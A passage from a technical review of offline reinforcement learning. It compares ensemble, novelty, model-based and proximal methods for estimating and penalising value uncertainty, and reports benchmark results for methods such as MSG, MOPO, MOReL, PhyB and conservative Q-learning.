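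In a second example, an agent moved steadily to the right along a track whose middle third had no data. With independent targets, the networks' estimates differed most for states from which the agent still had to cross the gap, as they should. Shared targets gave similar lower bounds, so they did no visible harm. When the researchers widened the networks, using the parameterisation that the theorem assumes, the spread of the estimates shrank and lost this pattern. The theorem therefore describes networks whose spread is less informative than that of the finite networks people use.

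### MSG and its benchmark results

Ghasemipour and colleagues' own algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and chooses actions by the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must reach the far corner of a maze. The recordings show the robot running along arbitrary paths, so the learner has to join pieces of different paths. A reward comes only at the goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. These were the results in 2022, with implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, as the strongest earlier method:

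| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large maze, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Changing two lines of code to give MSG shared targets made it fail completely on these mazes with either ensemble size. On simpler walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over 4 networks did as well as MSG, while one over 64 networks did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. But An and colleagues had found that larger ensembles with a shared minimum did better on such tasks. The two groups used different implementations and settings, so it is unclear how often sharing targets hurts performance outside the mazes.

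The best settings for MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed and the ensemble measured their size correctly, an estimate would be more than four standard deviations too high only about once in 30,000 cases. That such large multiples were needed suggests that the ensemble's spread often understates the error. Ghasemipour and colleagues found these settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do.

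MSG also includes an optional term, adapted from conservative Q-learning, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. The term helped when the data came only from experts. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest this is because an ensemble can't predict the value of poor actions if the data contain none. It also helped with robots such as Hopper, for which small deviations can have large consequences. On the large "play" maze, MSG performed best without it.

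An ensemble of 64 separate networks is expensive. It trained at 11 percent of the speed of a single network, while an ensemble of 4 trained at 64 percent. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs from research on ordinary prediction:

- A multi-head network shares all layers except the last, which produces 64 separate estimates. It trained at 88 percent of the single-network speed.
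- A multi-input network takes 64 copies of the input and returns 64 estimates, sharing everything in between. It trained at 61 percent.
- A batch ensemble shares one large set of weights and gives each member a small adjustment to it. It trained at 29 percent.

Batch ensembles did well on the walking and running tasks, but with most settings all three designs failed on the mazes. One likely reason is that members with shared weights also share many errors, so their disagreement doesn't reflect those errors.

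### Resampled data and unstable early estimates

Bootstrapping is another way to make ensemble members differ. Each network trains on a different random resample of the records, so their disagreement also reflects which records happened to enter the dataset. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base their algorithm, SCORE, on this idea. The target for network i is

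r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′) − β · u(s, a)

where Qᵢ(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate at the next state, u(s, a) is the ensemble's standard deviation at the recorded pair, and β is the pessimism coefficient. In the published pseudocode, all the networks train on the same batches of records, so only their starting weights make them differ.

Each network uses its own estimate of the next state's value, but all subtract the same penalty inside the target. Ghasemipour and colleagues' theorem does not cover this combination, but the same see-saw effect could in principle turn part of the penalty into a bonus elsewhere.

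Deng and colleagues found that a bootstrapped ensemble alone did not estimate uncertainty well enough. Early in training, the estimates still depend heavily on the random starting weights, and the policy can drift towards actions that look good only because of those weights. SCORE starts with a strong penalty for departing from the recorded actions and gradually reduces it to zero. By then, the networks have learned from the recorded data, so their disagreement is a more meaningful measure of uncertainty. They report that SCORE trained about 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method.

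Their theory starts from the same definition of a valid uncertainty function that Jin and colleagues use. To justify using the standard deviation in place of such a function, they argue that a bootstrapped ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior. This gives reason to expect the standard deviation to track the error, but it does not establish a bound. Their convergence proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm.

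Pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL), which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, also penalises unrecorded actions directly. According to Wang, Li and colleagues in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it draws extra actions from outside the dataset and applies a separate uncertainty penalty to them. In their own, similar algorithm, the target for such an action is the network's current estimate minus a multiple of the ensemble's spread, because the data contain no outcome for it. If the estimate is 9 and the penalty is 1, the network trains towards 8. Penalising unrecorded actions directly lets PBRL use fewer networks than EDAC.

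### Random priors and epistemic neural networks

When all members of an ensemble train towards the same target, the training loss is lowest if they agree exactly. Chenreddy and Delage point out that the spread of their predictions can therefore collapse to zero unless the designer preserves it, for example by stopping training early or adding a randomised prior.

A randomised prior is a second network whose random weights stay fixed during training. The learner adds its output to that of the trainable network. Suppose the prior adds 2 to one ensemble member's estimate for some action and subtracts 1 from another's. If the data cover the action well, the trainable networks learn to cancel these amounts; otherwise, the two estimates may still differ by about 3. This difference depends on the scale the designer chose for the random weights, so it can't bound the error without some further argument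 for that scale.

An epistemic neural network, or epinet, uses such a prior to imitate a large ensemble with one main network and a small extra one. The main network gives the average value of each action. The extra network has a trainable part and a fixed random part. It takes the main network's internal features and a list of random numbers, z, and returns an amount to add to each average. Each draw of z acts like a different ensemble member. Training adds a little noise that depends on z to each record's target, which has an effect similar to training each member on a different resample of the data.

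Chenreddy and Delage's algorithm, ERSAC, uses these draws to form a joint set of plausible values for all the actions in a state, and scores a policy by its worst case in that set. SAC-N corresponds to a box, in which every action can take its lowest estimate at the same time. This can be too cautious for a policy that mixes actions. Suppose one network estimates the values of two treatments as 6 and 8, and another estimates them as 8 and 6. An even mixture is worth 7 under both networks, but its worst case in the box is 6. Its worst case is 7 in a convex hull, which contains only the networks' estimates and their weighted averages.

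The main version of ERSAC uses an ellipsoid, which subtracts

ρ · √( πᵀ Σ π )

from the policy's average value. Here π is the list of probabilities with which the policy chooses each action, Σ is the covariance matrix of the action values, and ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's value across draws of z. In the example with two treatments, it is 1 for either treatment alone and 0 for the even mixture. If the extra network's output is linear in z, the algorithm can calculate Σ exactly without drawing samples.

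Chenreddy and Delage tested ERSAC on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They varied the dataset size and the behaviour policy's risk sensitivity. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100.

| Task and number of recorded steps | Behaviour policy | SAC-N | ERSAC with epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 90 | 76 | 77 |
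| CartPole, 10,000 | 90 | 96 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 89 | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 89 | 98 | 106 |

The advantage was largest on LunarLander with little data. On CartPole with 1,000 steps, both methods did worse than the policy that produced the data. A training epoch on the largest LunarLander dataset took 0.10 seconds with the epinet and 0.35 seconds with SAC-N. The epinet was faster because Σ was calculated directly; the version that drew samples from the epinet took 0.60 seconds.

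The epinet version scored 5 to 20 points higher than SAC-N on each of five Atari games. On Seaquest and Hero, it also scored about 2 points higher than the better of conservative and implicit Q-learning. With three runs per game and standard deviations of 5 or 6 points, differences this small could be due to chance. On Breakout, Pong and Q*bert, one or both of those methods scored slightly higher than the epinet version.

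ERSAC trains on a shared pessimistic target, the approach that failed on the mazes in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. Chenreddy and Delage's experiments don't include AntMaze or MSG, so they don't show whether an epinet avoids that failure.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an action is

A learner can measure how much a state-action pair differs from the recorded ones, rather than compare value estimates. Random network distillation does this with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on recorded pairs. The second network usually reproduces the output well for pairs like those in the data and badly for others, so its error measures novelty. Nikulin and colleagues applied this method to offline reinforcement learning in 2023. It needs only two extra networks rather than a large ensemble.

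Novelty measures uncertainty about values less directly than disagreement does, because novelty scores are calculated without using rewards or later consequences. Suppose two drugs are equally unfamiliar, but one could change whether a patient survives and the other could only change how long a mild rash lasts. Both could receive the same novelty score, even though the possible error in value is much greater for the first drug. A common action can also have a badly estimated value if it leads to rare states.

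Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2025) use familiarity only to choose which actions to penalise. They train a model called a Flow-GAN to estimate how densely the recorded data cover each region. At each training step, the current policy proposes actions, and the algorithm ranks them by density. It then lowers the values of all but the densest by ω times the ensemble's standard deviation. This avoids penalising familiar actions that the policy proposes, but it requires training both an ensemble and a density model.

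The algorithm was compared with six others on 15 D4RL datasets of simulated robots walking, running and hopping. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' algorithm | 84.5 |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 78.8 |
| PBRL | 75.0 |
| PBRL with density-based selection | 79.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 66.7 |
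| Conservative Q-learning with density-based selection | 75.9 |

Selecting actions by density helped the existing methods too. However, the comparison leaves out SAC-N, EDAC and MSG. The new algorithm also did worse than mildly conservative Q-learning on two of the three datasets of random behaviour, scoring 19.6 against 28.5 on HalfCheetah and 11.3 against 17.0 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

Wang and colleagues adjust ω during training. Their published rule minimises ω times the average difference between an estimate and its penalised target. That difference is ω times the spread, so the rule minimises ω² times the average spread, which always pushes ω towards zero. This may help prevent excessive pessimism, but the rule does not tie the penalty to the actual error.

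They also compared value estimates on 100 test samples from Hopper with those of an agent trained online, and their algorithm's estimates were closer than PBRL's. But the online agent's estimates describe its own policy. An offline policy that acts differently has different true values, so the comparison does not directly measure the error of the offline estimates.

### Using two existing value networks

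Many offline algorithms already contain two value networks. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses the gap between their estimates to measure uncertainty, which adds no networks and little computation. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. If the estimates are 9 and 7, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 1, and the lower bound with a coefficient of 1 is 8 − 1 = 7. The paper uses a coefficient of 1 throughout, so its lower bound is always the smaller of the two estimates.

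The algorithm uses the lower bound in a new way, moving each action the policy proposes a short distance in the direction that raises the bound fastest. It then uses the shifted action to calculate training targets and update the policy. The maximum distance shrinks to zero during training.

Two estimates give a very noisy measure of spread. If both are independent draws from the same normal distribution, they differ by less than a fifth of its standard deviation about 11 percent of the time. An action's value estimate can therefore appear almost certain even when it is unreliable.

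The method still improved two existing algorithms on D4RL: TD3BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, and diffusion Q-learning, which uses a generative model as its policy. The table shows total scores.

| Datasets | TD3BC | With auxiliary policy | Diffusion Q-learning | With auxiliary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion | 677.5 | 703.3 | 791.2 | 811.2 |
| 2 robot hand | 9.9 | 124.6 | 130.1 | 139.3 |
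| 6 AntMaze | 163.8 | 425.6 | 417.7 | 478.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 14.5 percent gain for TD3BC on the robot-hand tasks, but this does not match their scores. The figure matches the AntMaze gain for diffusion Q-learning. On NeoRL-2, a benchmark with features of real applications such as time delays, the method raised TD3BC's total over seven tasks from 448.6 to 465.6 but lowered its score on one of them, a rocket-recovery task.

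The large mazes remain difficult. The better of the two new versions scored 65.2 on "play" and 60.1 on "diverse". MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 in 2022, although it used 64 networks and separate settings for each dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also compared value estimates with the discounted returns that the policies earned from 1,000 starting states, which tests accuracy more directly than a benchmark score does. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the auxiliary policy reduced TD3BC's average error from 132.9 to 17.5. On the large "play" maze, it reduced the error only from 110.9 to 64.3, almost the same as conservative Q-learning's 65.8.

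They prove that the value updates converge, but the proof assumes that the shifted action always has lower uncertainty than the original one, which need not be true. If a step raises the mean estimate by 3 and the standard deviation by 1, the lower bound rises by 2, so the algorithm takes the step even though uncertainty has increased. Even where the assumption holds, the estimates could converge to values that are far too high.

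## How is uncertainty computed for learned models of the environment?

Value networks train on targets that contain their own estimates, so an error at one state can spread to others. A learner can also start with the simpler task of predicting the next state and reward from the current state and action. The recorded outcomes stay fixed throughout training, so this is an ordinary prediction problem, for which ensembles are well studied. The trained model then serves as a simulator. The learner starts from a recorded state and repeatedly uses the current policy to choose an action and the model to predict the next state. It can generate as much simulated experience as it needs and train a policy on it with standard algorithms.

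Experience generated by a learned model can include states and actions that are not in the dataset. This helps where the model generalises well, but a policy trained on this experience will also shift towards states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use an ensemble of models to discourage this.

### A penalty on imagined rewards

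Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how model errors affect a policy's return. Let V be the policy's true value function, and suppose the rewards are known. Then

return in the model − true return = γ · Σ d(s, a) · [ Ê V(s′) − E V(s′) ]

where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the model, Ê is the average over the model's next states, and E is the average over the real ones. The terms in this sum are one-step gaps like the one behind the overestimate of 3.4 for "always wait" in the hospital example.

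The learner doesn't know V, so it needs a bound on the difference in brackets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance everywhere, the learner can train on the penalised reward

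r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), with λ = γ / (1 − γ)

and no policy's penalised return in the model will exceed its true return. The penalty can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the model's recovery rate after treatment is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.43. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 9 × 0.07 = 0.63 for each day of treatment. The actual effect on the value is only about 0.13, because being ill rather than well costs a treated patient about 2 of the possible 10.

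The total variation distance is also unknown, so MOPO uses a substitute. Each network in its ensemble predicts the mean and noise level of a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The penalty is the largest noise level that any network predicts, multiplied by a coefficient that the user chooses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this substitute has no theoretical guarantee.

On 12 D4RL datasets of simulated robots, soft actor-critic, which uses no model, averaged 4.1. MBPO, an online method that trains on experience generated by a learned model without a penalty, averaged 23.5, and MOPO, which adds the penalty, averaged 36.7. The penalty raised the score on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a Hopper dataset containing expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0, and simple imitation 111.9.

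In another test, the researchers took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best of the methods that keep the policy near the recorded behaviour scored 1,070.

### An absorbing state for unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's predicted next-state distribution is within total variation distance ε of the true one. If the agent reaches an unknown pair in the model, it moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives the lowest possible reward at every step. The learner then looks for the best policy in this altered model.

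With a large dataset and a good planner, the main loss comes from the best policy entering unknown regions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound on this loss is 2/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 181 if T is 10 and 27 if T is 200. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and a bound of 181 is only slightly tighter than that.

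The practical version of MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold that the user sets. Without this check, policies trained in the model often did about as well as those from earlier offline methods, but on three of four robots they could deteriorate after a few hundred updates. MOReL's policies improved steadily, and their value in the altered model never substantially exceeded their true value, as the theory predicts.

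MOPO's penalty can allow a brief risk that MOReL's threshold rules out. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, but one step is uncertain and MOPO subtracts 2 for it. Ignoring discounting, MOPO scores the route at 8 and selects it over a fully known route worth 6. If the uncertainty at that step exceeds MOReL's threshold, MOReL sends the policy to HALT there and selects the known route.

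### Why both count as uncertainty-penalised methods

Buckman and colleagues argue that planning in a pessimistic model implicitly defines a value function, and that the value functions of MOPO and MOReL satisfy the same equation as their own uncertainty-aware method. For MOPO, the match is direct. The value v of a policy π in the penalised model satisfies

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ r̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) − λ · u(s, a) ]

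This is the naive update minus a penalty for uncertainty. When u bounds the total variation distance and the rewards are known, λ · u is a valid Bellman uncertainty function, even under the strict definition that covers every v. Yu and colleagues' guarantee then has the same form as Buckman and colleagues' bound with a pessimism coefficient of 1:

suboptimality ≤ inf { shortfall of π + 2λ · Σ d(s, a) · u(s, a) }

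MOReL fits the same equation with an all-or-nothing penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and HALT gives a reward of 0, MOReL replaces the value of the next state with 0 for unknown state-action pairs. This is the same as subtracting γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) from the naive update for unknown pairs and nothing for known ones. The model can still be off by up to ε at known pairs, so MOReL's guarantee includes a separate term for that error.

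Because of the shared equation, Buckman and colleagues' suboptimality bound applies to both methods if each method's uncertainty function is valid. Buckman and colleagues object that both methods use ensembles to compute the penalty, a choice they consider poorly motivated in theory.

### Predicted noise and disagreement

The two practical penalties measure different things. Suppose five models predict how a drug will change a patient's blood pressure. The table shows one case in which the models agree on the mean but predict a lot of noise, and another in which they predict little noise but disagree on the mean.

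| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Predicted noise, each model | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 0 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0 | 1.41 |
| Combined standard deviation | 1 | 1.42 |

The combined figure is the square root of the average noise variance plus the variance of the means.

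If the drug's effect really varies this much between patients, the noise in the first case is aleatoric. Bellman uncertainty compares expected values, so it could be close to zero. MOPO would still penalise the drug and might reject a good treatment just because its outcome is random. In the second case, the drug's average effect is uncertain, but MOPO's penalty is only a tenth as large.

Papers often call both quantities epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and measured by ensemble disagreement. But Yu and colleagues, who introduced MOPO, used the largest predicted noise, which they hoped would capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that this was the only estimator they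 tried. Later work has kept the name but changed the measure. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

### Comparing penalties with true model error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six penalties on the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets from the same robot. In a harder test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' imagined steps in the real simulator to find the true next states.

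The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error. A correlation of 1 means the penalty ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about their order.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
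| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Combined variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Predicted noise did almost as well as disagreement, probably because these simulators are deterministic. Any noise a model predicts there reflects its failure to fit the data, so it can indicate error. The result may not carry over to tasks with real randomness, such as medical treatment. On HalfCheetah, all of the better penalties were less accurate for policies that exploited the model, which are the policies for which offline learning most depends on them.

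A high rank correlation also doesn't make a penalty a valid bound, since halving every penalty would leave the correlation unchanged. And the penalties were imprecise at identifying the worst errors. When Lu and colleagues used them to flag the worst 1 percent of imagined steps, the best penalty had an average precision of 0.27. Roughly speaking, a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst, compared with 1 percent for random guessing.

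The penalties tracked prediction error better than they tracked distance from the recorded data. This can be an advantage, because it lets the policy use unfamiliar states where the model happens to be accurate. But a network can also map very different inputs to similar internal features, so an ensemble's uncertainty estimates may be unjustifiably low far from the data.

Penalties based on a maximum tend to grow with the size of the ensemble, so users have to adjust the coefficient whenever they add models. The combined standard deviation changes much less. Lu and colleagues used it with 20-step imagined trajectories and one setting for all datasets, and raised the average score to 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their own implementation of MOPO. Searching for the best settings on each dataset separately raised the average to 65.2.

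That search selected a combined measure for nine datasets and the predicted noise for three. The best coefficients ranged from 0.2 to 39, so a poorly chosen coefficient could easily hide the benefit of a good uncertainty measure. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicted return and uncertainty as two separate objectives, which avoids committing to one coefficient.

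MOReL's published average was 64.4, almost the same as the tuned result, but it came from a newer version of the benchmark whose recorded behaviour was better. The difference between MOReL and the original MOPO therefore can't show how much using disagreement helped.

### How errors build up over imagined steps

Each imagined step starts from the state the model predicted at the previous step, so errors can accumulate. Suppose every prediction is off by 0.01 in the same direction, and the environment multiplies existing error by 1.2 at each step. The imagined state is then off by 0.07 after five steps and by 1.9 after twenty. If the environment instead multiplies existing error by 0.8, the total error never exceeds 0.05.

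A per-step penalty estimates the error in the next prediction from the imagined state, not this drift. Yu and colleagues' formula shows that one-step errors are enough in principle, because their effects on the true value add up to the whole error in the return. But the same one-step error can have very different effects. Suppose the reward changes by 1 for each unit of position, 20 steps remain, and γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the next state changes its value by about 1.6 in the environment that amplifies errors and by 0.05 in the one that shrinks them. MOPO multiplies its penalty by the same coefficient everywhere, so it can't account for such differences within a task.

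Worst-case guarantees have to assume that each error substantially lowers the return. In MOReL's bound, the term for errors at known state-action pairs is 4γε/(1 − γ)² when rewards lie between −1 and 1. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which errors can occur, and the other from how much each error can change later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the term is 396, almost twice the full range of possible returns. Reducing it to 20 would require lowering the tolerance ε to about 0.0005.

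MOPO limits the accumulation of model errors by imagining at most five steps from each recorded state and using a value network to estimate all later rewards, which makes errors in that network's estimates matter more. Lu and colleagues found that longer imagined trajectories often worked better if the penalty was also larger, with the best lengths ranging from 5 to 47 steps. In their experiments, model errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and the imagined trajectory could return to realistic states after a spike. A penalty that rises during these spikes can therefore make long trajectories usable.

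Other methods end the trajectory when the model becomes unreliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) does this when disagreement exceeds a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its stopping rule is equivalent to MOReL with a HALT state that gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward. Stopping with zero reward is pessimistic only if continuing would have produced a positive return. If future rewards are mostly negative, the policy may learn to enter unreliable regions to end the trajectory early.

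### Training on the most pessimistic models

The penalties so far measure uncertainty about the next state, whether or not it affects later rewards. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, compare the values that different models imply. Their method, PhyB, treats the environment's dynamics as a random variable and represents beliefs about it with a large pool of trained models, all equally likely at first. Each round of training has four steps:

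1. Draw N models from the pool.
2. For each state and action, calculate the average value of the next state under each model.
3. Keep the k models with the lowest values and give each a weight proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is the model's value and λ controls how evenly the weights are spread.
4. Use the weighted average in the Bellman update, then improve the policy while limiting how far it moves from the previous round's policy.

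Suppose ten models give values of 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 and so on up to 8.8. With the paper's standard settings of k = 5 and λ = 0.33, the lowest model gets 48 percent of the weight and the next lowest 26 percent, which gives a weighted average of 7.2. The plain average of all ten is 7.9, and the lowest value is 7.0. If all the models agreed, PhyB would deduct nothing, however much noise they predicted. It also deducts nothing for disagreement that doesn't affect value. Like the rectangular sets described earlier, PhyB picks the worst cases separately for each state and action, so it can be too cautious over a whole trajectory.

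On 18 D4RL datasets, PhyB averaged 91.0 and had the highest score on 12. PMDB, an earlier method that also maintains a belief over models, averaged 88.2, and MOReL averaged 65.1. The weighting seems to matter, because replacing the weighted average with a single model from the pessimistic subset lowered the score from 109.4 to 97.6 on one Hopper dataset and from 85.4 to 67.1 on one Walker2d dataset.

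Lin and colleagues also tested a task with real randomness, in which an agent must sell an asset by a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. PhyB scored 101.6 and MOPO 64.7. The gap is consistent with the concern about penalising noise, but the two methods differ in many other ways. TD3BC, which uses no model, scored 100.4, within PhyB's margin of error.

The evidence that PhyB's estimates are pessimistic is limited. In a plot for HalfCheetah, the estimated return stayed slightly below the true return throughout training. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the "strict lower bound" the paper describes. Even if the true dynamics are certain to be among the N models, the estimate can exceed the true return by up to λγ · ln k/(1 − γ) on average. With the standard settings and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 53. It falls to zero only if k is 1 or λ approaches zero, and in either case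 the method relies entirely on the worst model.

Less pessimism than the standard setting also produced better policies. On three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, Lin and colleagues varied the number of models drawn and kept:

| Models drawn, models kept | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 10, 5 (standard) | 116.5 | 112.4 | 109.4 |
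| 12, 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 10, 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |

Lin and colleagues present these results as support for a theorem that drawing more models or keeping fewer lowers the value estimates. But the table shows the policies' actual returns, which the theorem does not cover. On these datasets, the best of these settings kept all the drawn models, and its only pessimism came from the weights.

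## Can staying close to the recorded behaviour replace an uncertainty estimate?

Every method described so far needs some measure of how wrong its estimates could be, and nobody can yet compute a useful measure with a guarantee for neural networks. Proximal methods don't need one. They penalise or forbid departures from the behaviour policy, because the data are most informative about the actions they contain most often. Buckman and colleagues derive this kind of penalty from an uncertainty penalty and use the derivation to argue that proximal methods are a poor substitute for uncertainty-based ones.

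### A penalty for departing from the records

They measure departure by the total variation distance between a policy's action probabilities and the recorded frequencies. If doctors treated 60 percent of ill patients and a new policy treats 90 percent, the distance is 0.3. In each state, a proximal method subtracts

α · TV(s) / (1 − γ)²

from the naive update, where TV(s) is the distance in state s.

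The derivation compares the value uncertainty of a policy π with that of the behaviour policy, π̂. Taking an action more often than π̂ does adds that action's uncertainty and removes the uncertainty of the actions it replaces. For any decomposable uncertainty function, this gives

μ^π = μ^π̂ + Σ d(s) · Σ [π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)] · w(s, a)

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits that π makes to state s, and w(s, a) is the total uncertainty from taking action a once and following π̂ afterwards. A learner that can't estimate w can still use its largest possible value. One-step uncertainty need never exceed 1/(1 − γ), and adding it up over all later steps gives at most 1/(1 − γ)². Buckman and colleagues apply this maximum to the probability that π adds and ignore the uncertainty that it removes. The added probability in a state is TV(s), so

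μ^π ≤ μ^π̂ + Σ d(s) · TV(s) / (1 − γ)²

The term μ^π̂ is the same for every policy, so dropping it does not change their ranking and leaves the proximal penalty with α = 1.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that proximal methods are uncertainty-aware methods with a trivial uncertainty function, which isn't quite right if taken literally. If every action had the maximum uncertainty, the added and removed amounts would cancel and there would be no penalty. The derivation produces a penalty by treating the added probability as completely unknown and the probability it replaces as fully known.

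They also call uncertainty-aware methods strictly better, since any sharper uncertainty function gives a tighter bound. This comparison of guarantees requires a valid uncertainty function, and a tighter bound doesn't always lead to a better policy.

The proximal bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, moving one percentage point of probability to another action incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and can gain at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The method therefore copies the recorded behaviour exactly, as it does whenever α is at least 1 − γ. It can depart from that behaviour only if the penalty coefficient is much smaller than the guarantee requires. The gridworld experiment used a coefficient of 1, while the theoretical value was 10,000.

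### Why more data do not weaken the penalty

Let c be the coefficient α/(1 − γ)². Moving probability from one action to a better one helps only if the better action's value is higher by more than c. Buckman and colleagues prove that the best choice in each state keeps the recorded probability of every action whose value is within c of the best action's, and moves the remaining probability to the best action.

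Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 ill days from expert doctors, who always treated, and 9,000 from people who tossed a coin to choose between treating and waiting. Overall, patients were treated on 55 percent of the 10,000 days. Under a policy that copies these frequencies, treating is worth about 0.6 more than waiting. With c = 1, this difference is too small to justify a change, so the proximal method still waits 45 percent of the time. Its policy is worth about 7.7 for an ill patient, compared with 8.2 for always treating.

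A hundred times as many records in the same proportions would give the same policy, even though the hospital would know the recovery rates almost exactly. Adding only coin-toss records would make the policy slightly worse. An uncertainty-aware method would always treat, because both actions have thousands of records and almost equal margins.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how often a state occurs. An action that makes up 1 percent of the records has one record in a state seen 100 times and 10,000 in a state seen a million times, but the penalty for switching to it is the same in both states. Reducing the coefficient as the dataset grows would help, but Buckman and colleagues argue that doing this in a principled way would require an uncertainty function.

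### Four widely used methods

The best-known practical methods differ in where they intervene, and the proximal label fits some better than others.

BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the policy. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) describes a version for discrete actions, in which a network estimates how often the behaviour policy takes each action. The learner then picks the highest-valued action among those that are at least τ times as frequent as the most common one. Buckman and colleagues class BCQ as proximal with a hard constraint. It does ignore the number of records, so with τ = 0.3 it would reject an action that makes up 1 percent of a million records. But it imposes no penalty within the permitted set, so in the coin-toss example the mixture would not stop it from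 always treating.

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unseen actions. Its training loss includes the term

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded)

where the sum runs over all actions. If a recorded action is valued at 8 and an unrecorded one at 9, this term pushes the first up and the second down with equal force. The original analysis of the algorithm, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues report it, treats this as an implicit uncertainty of π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1, where β is the behaviour policy. This depends only on relative frequencies, so the proximal label fits in that respect. Buckman and colleagues add that their proof covers such methods because each penalty can be written as an upper bound on total variation distance. For small changes this one is lower, though. Moving from a 50:50 mixture to 60:40 gives a distance of 0.1 and an average penalty of 0.04.

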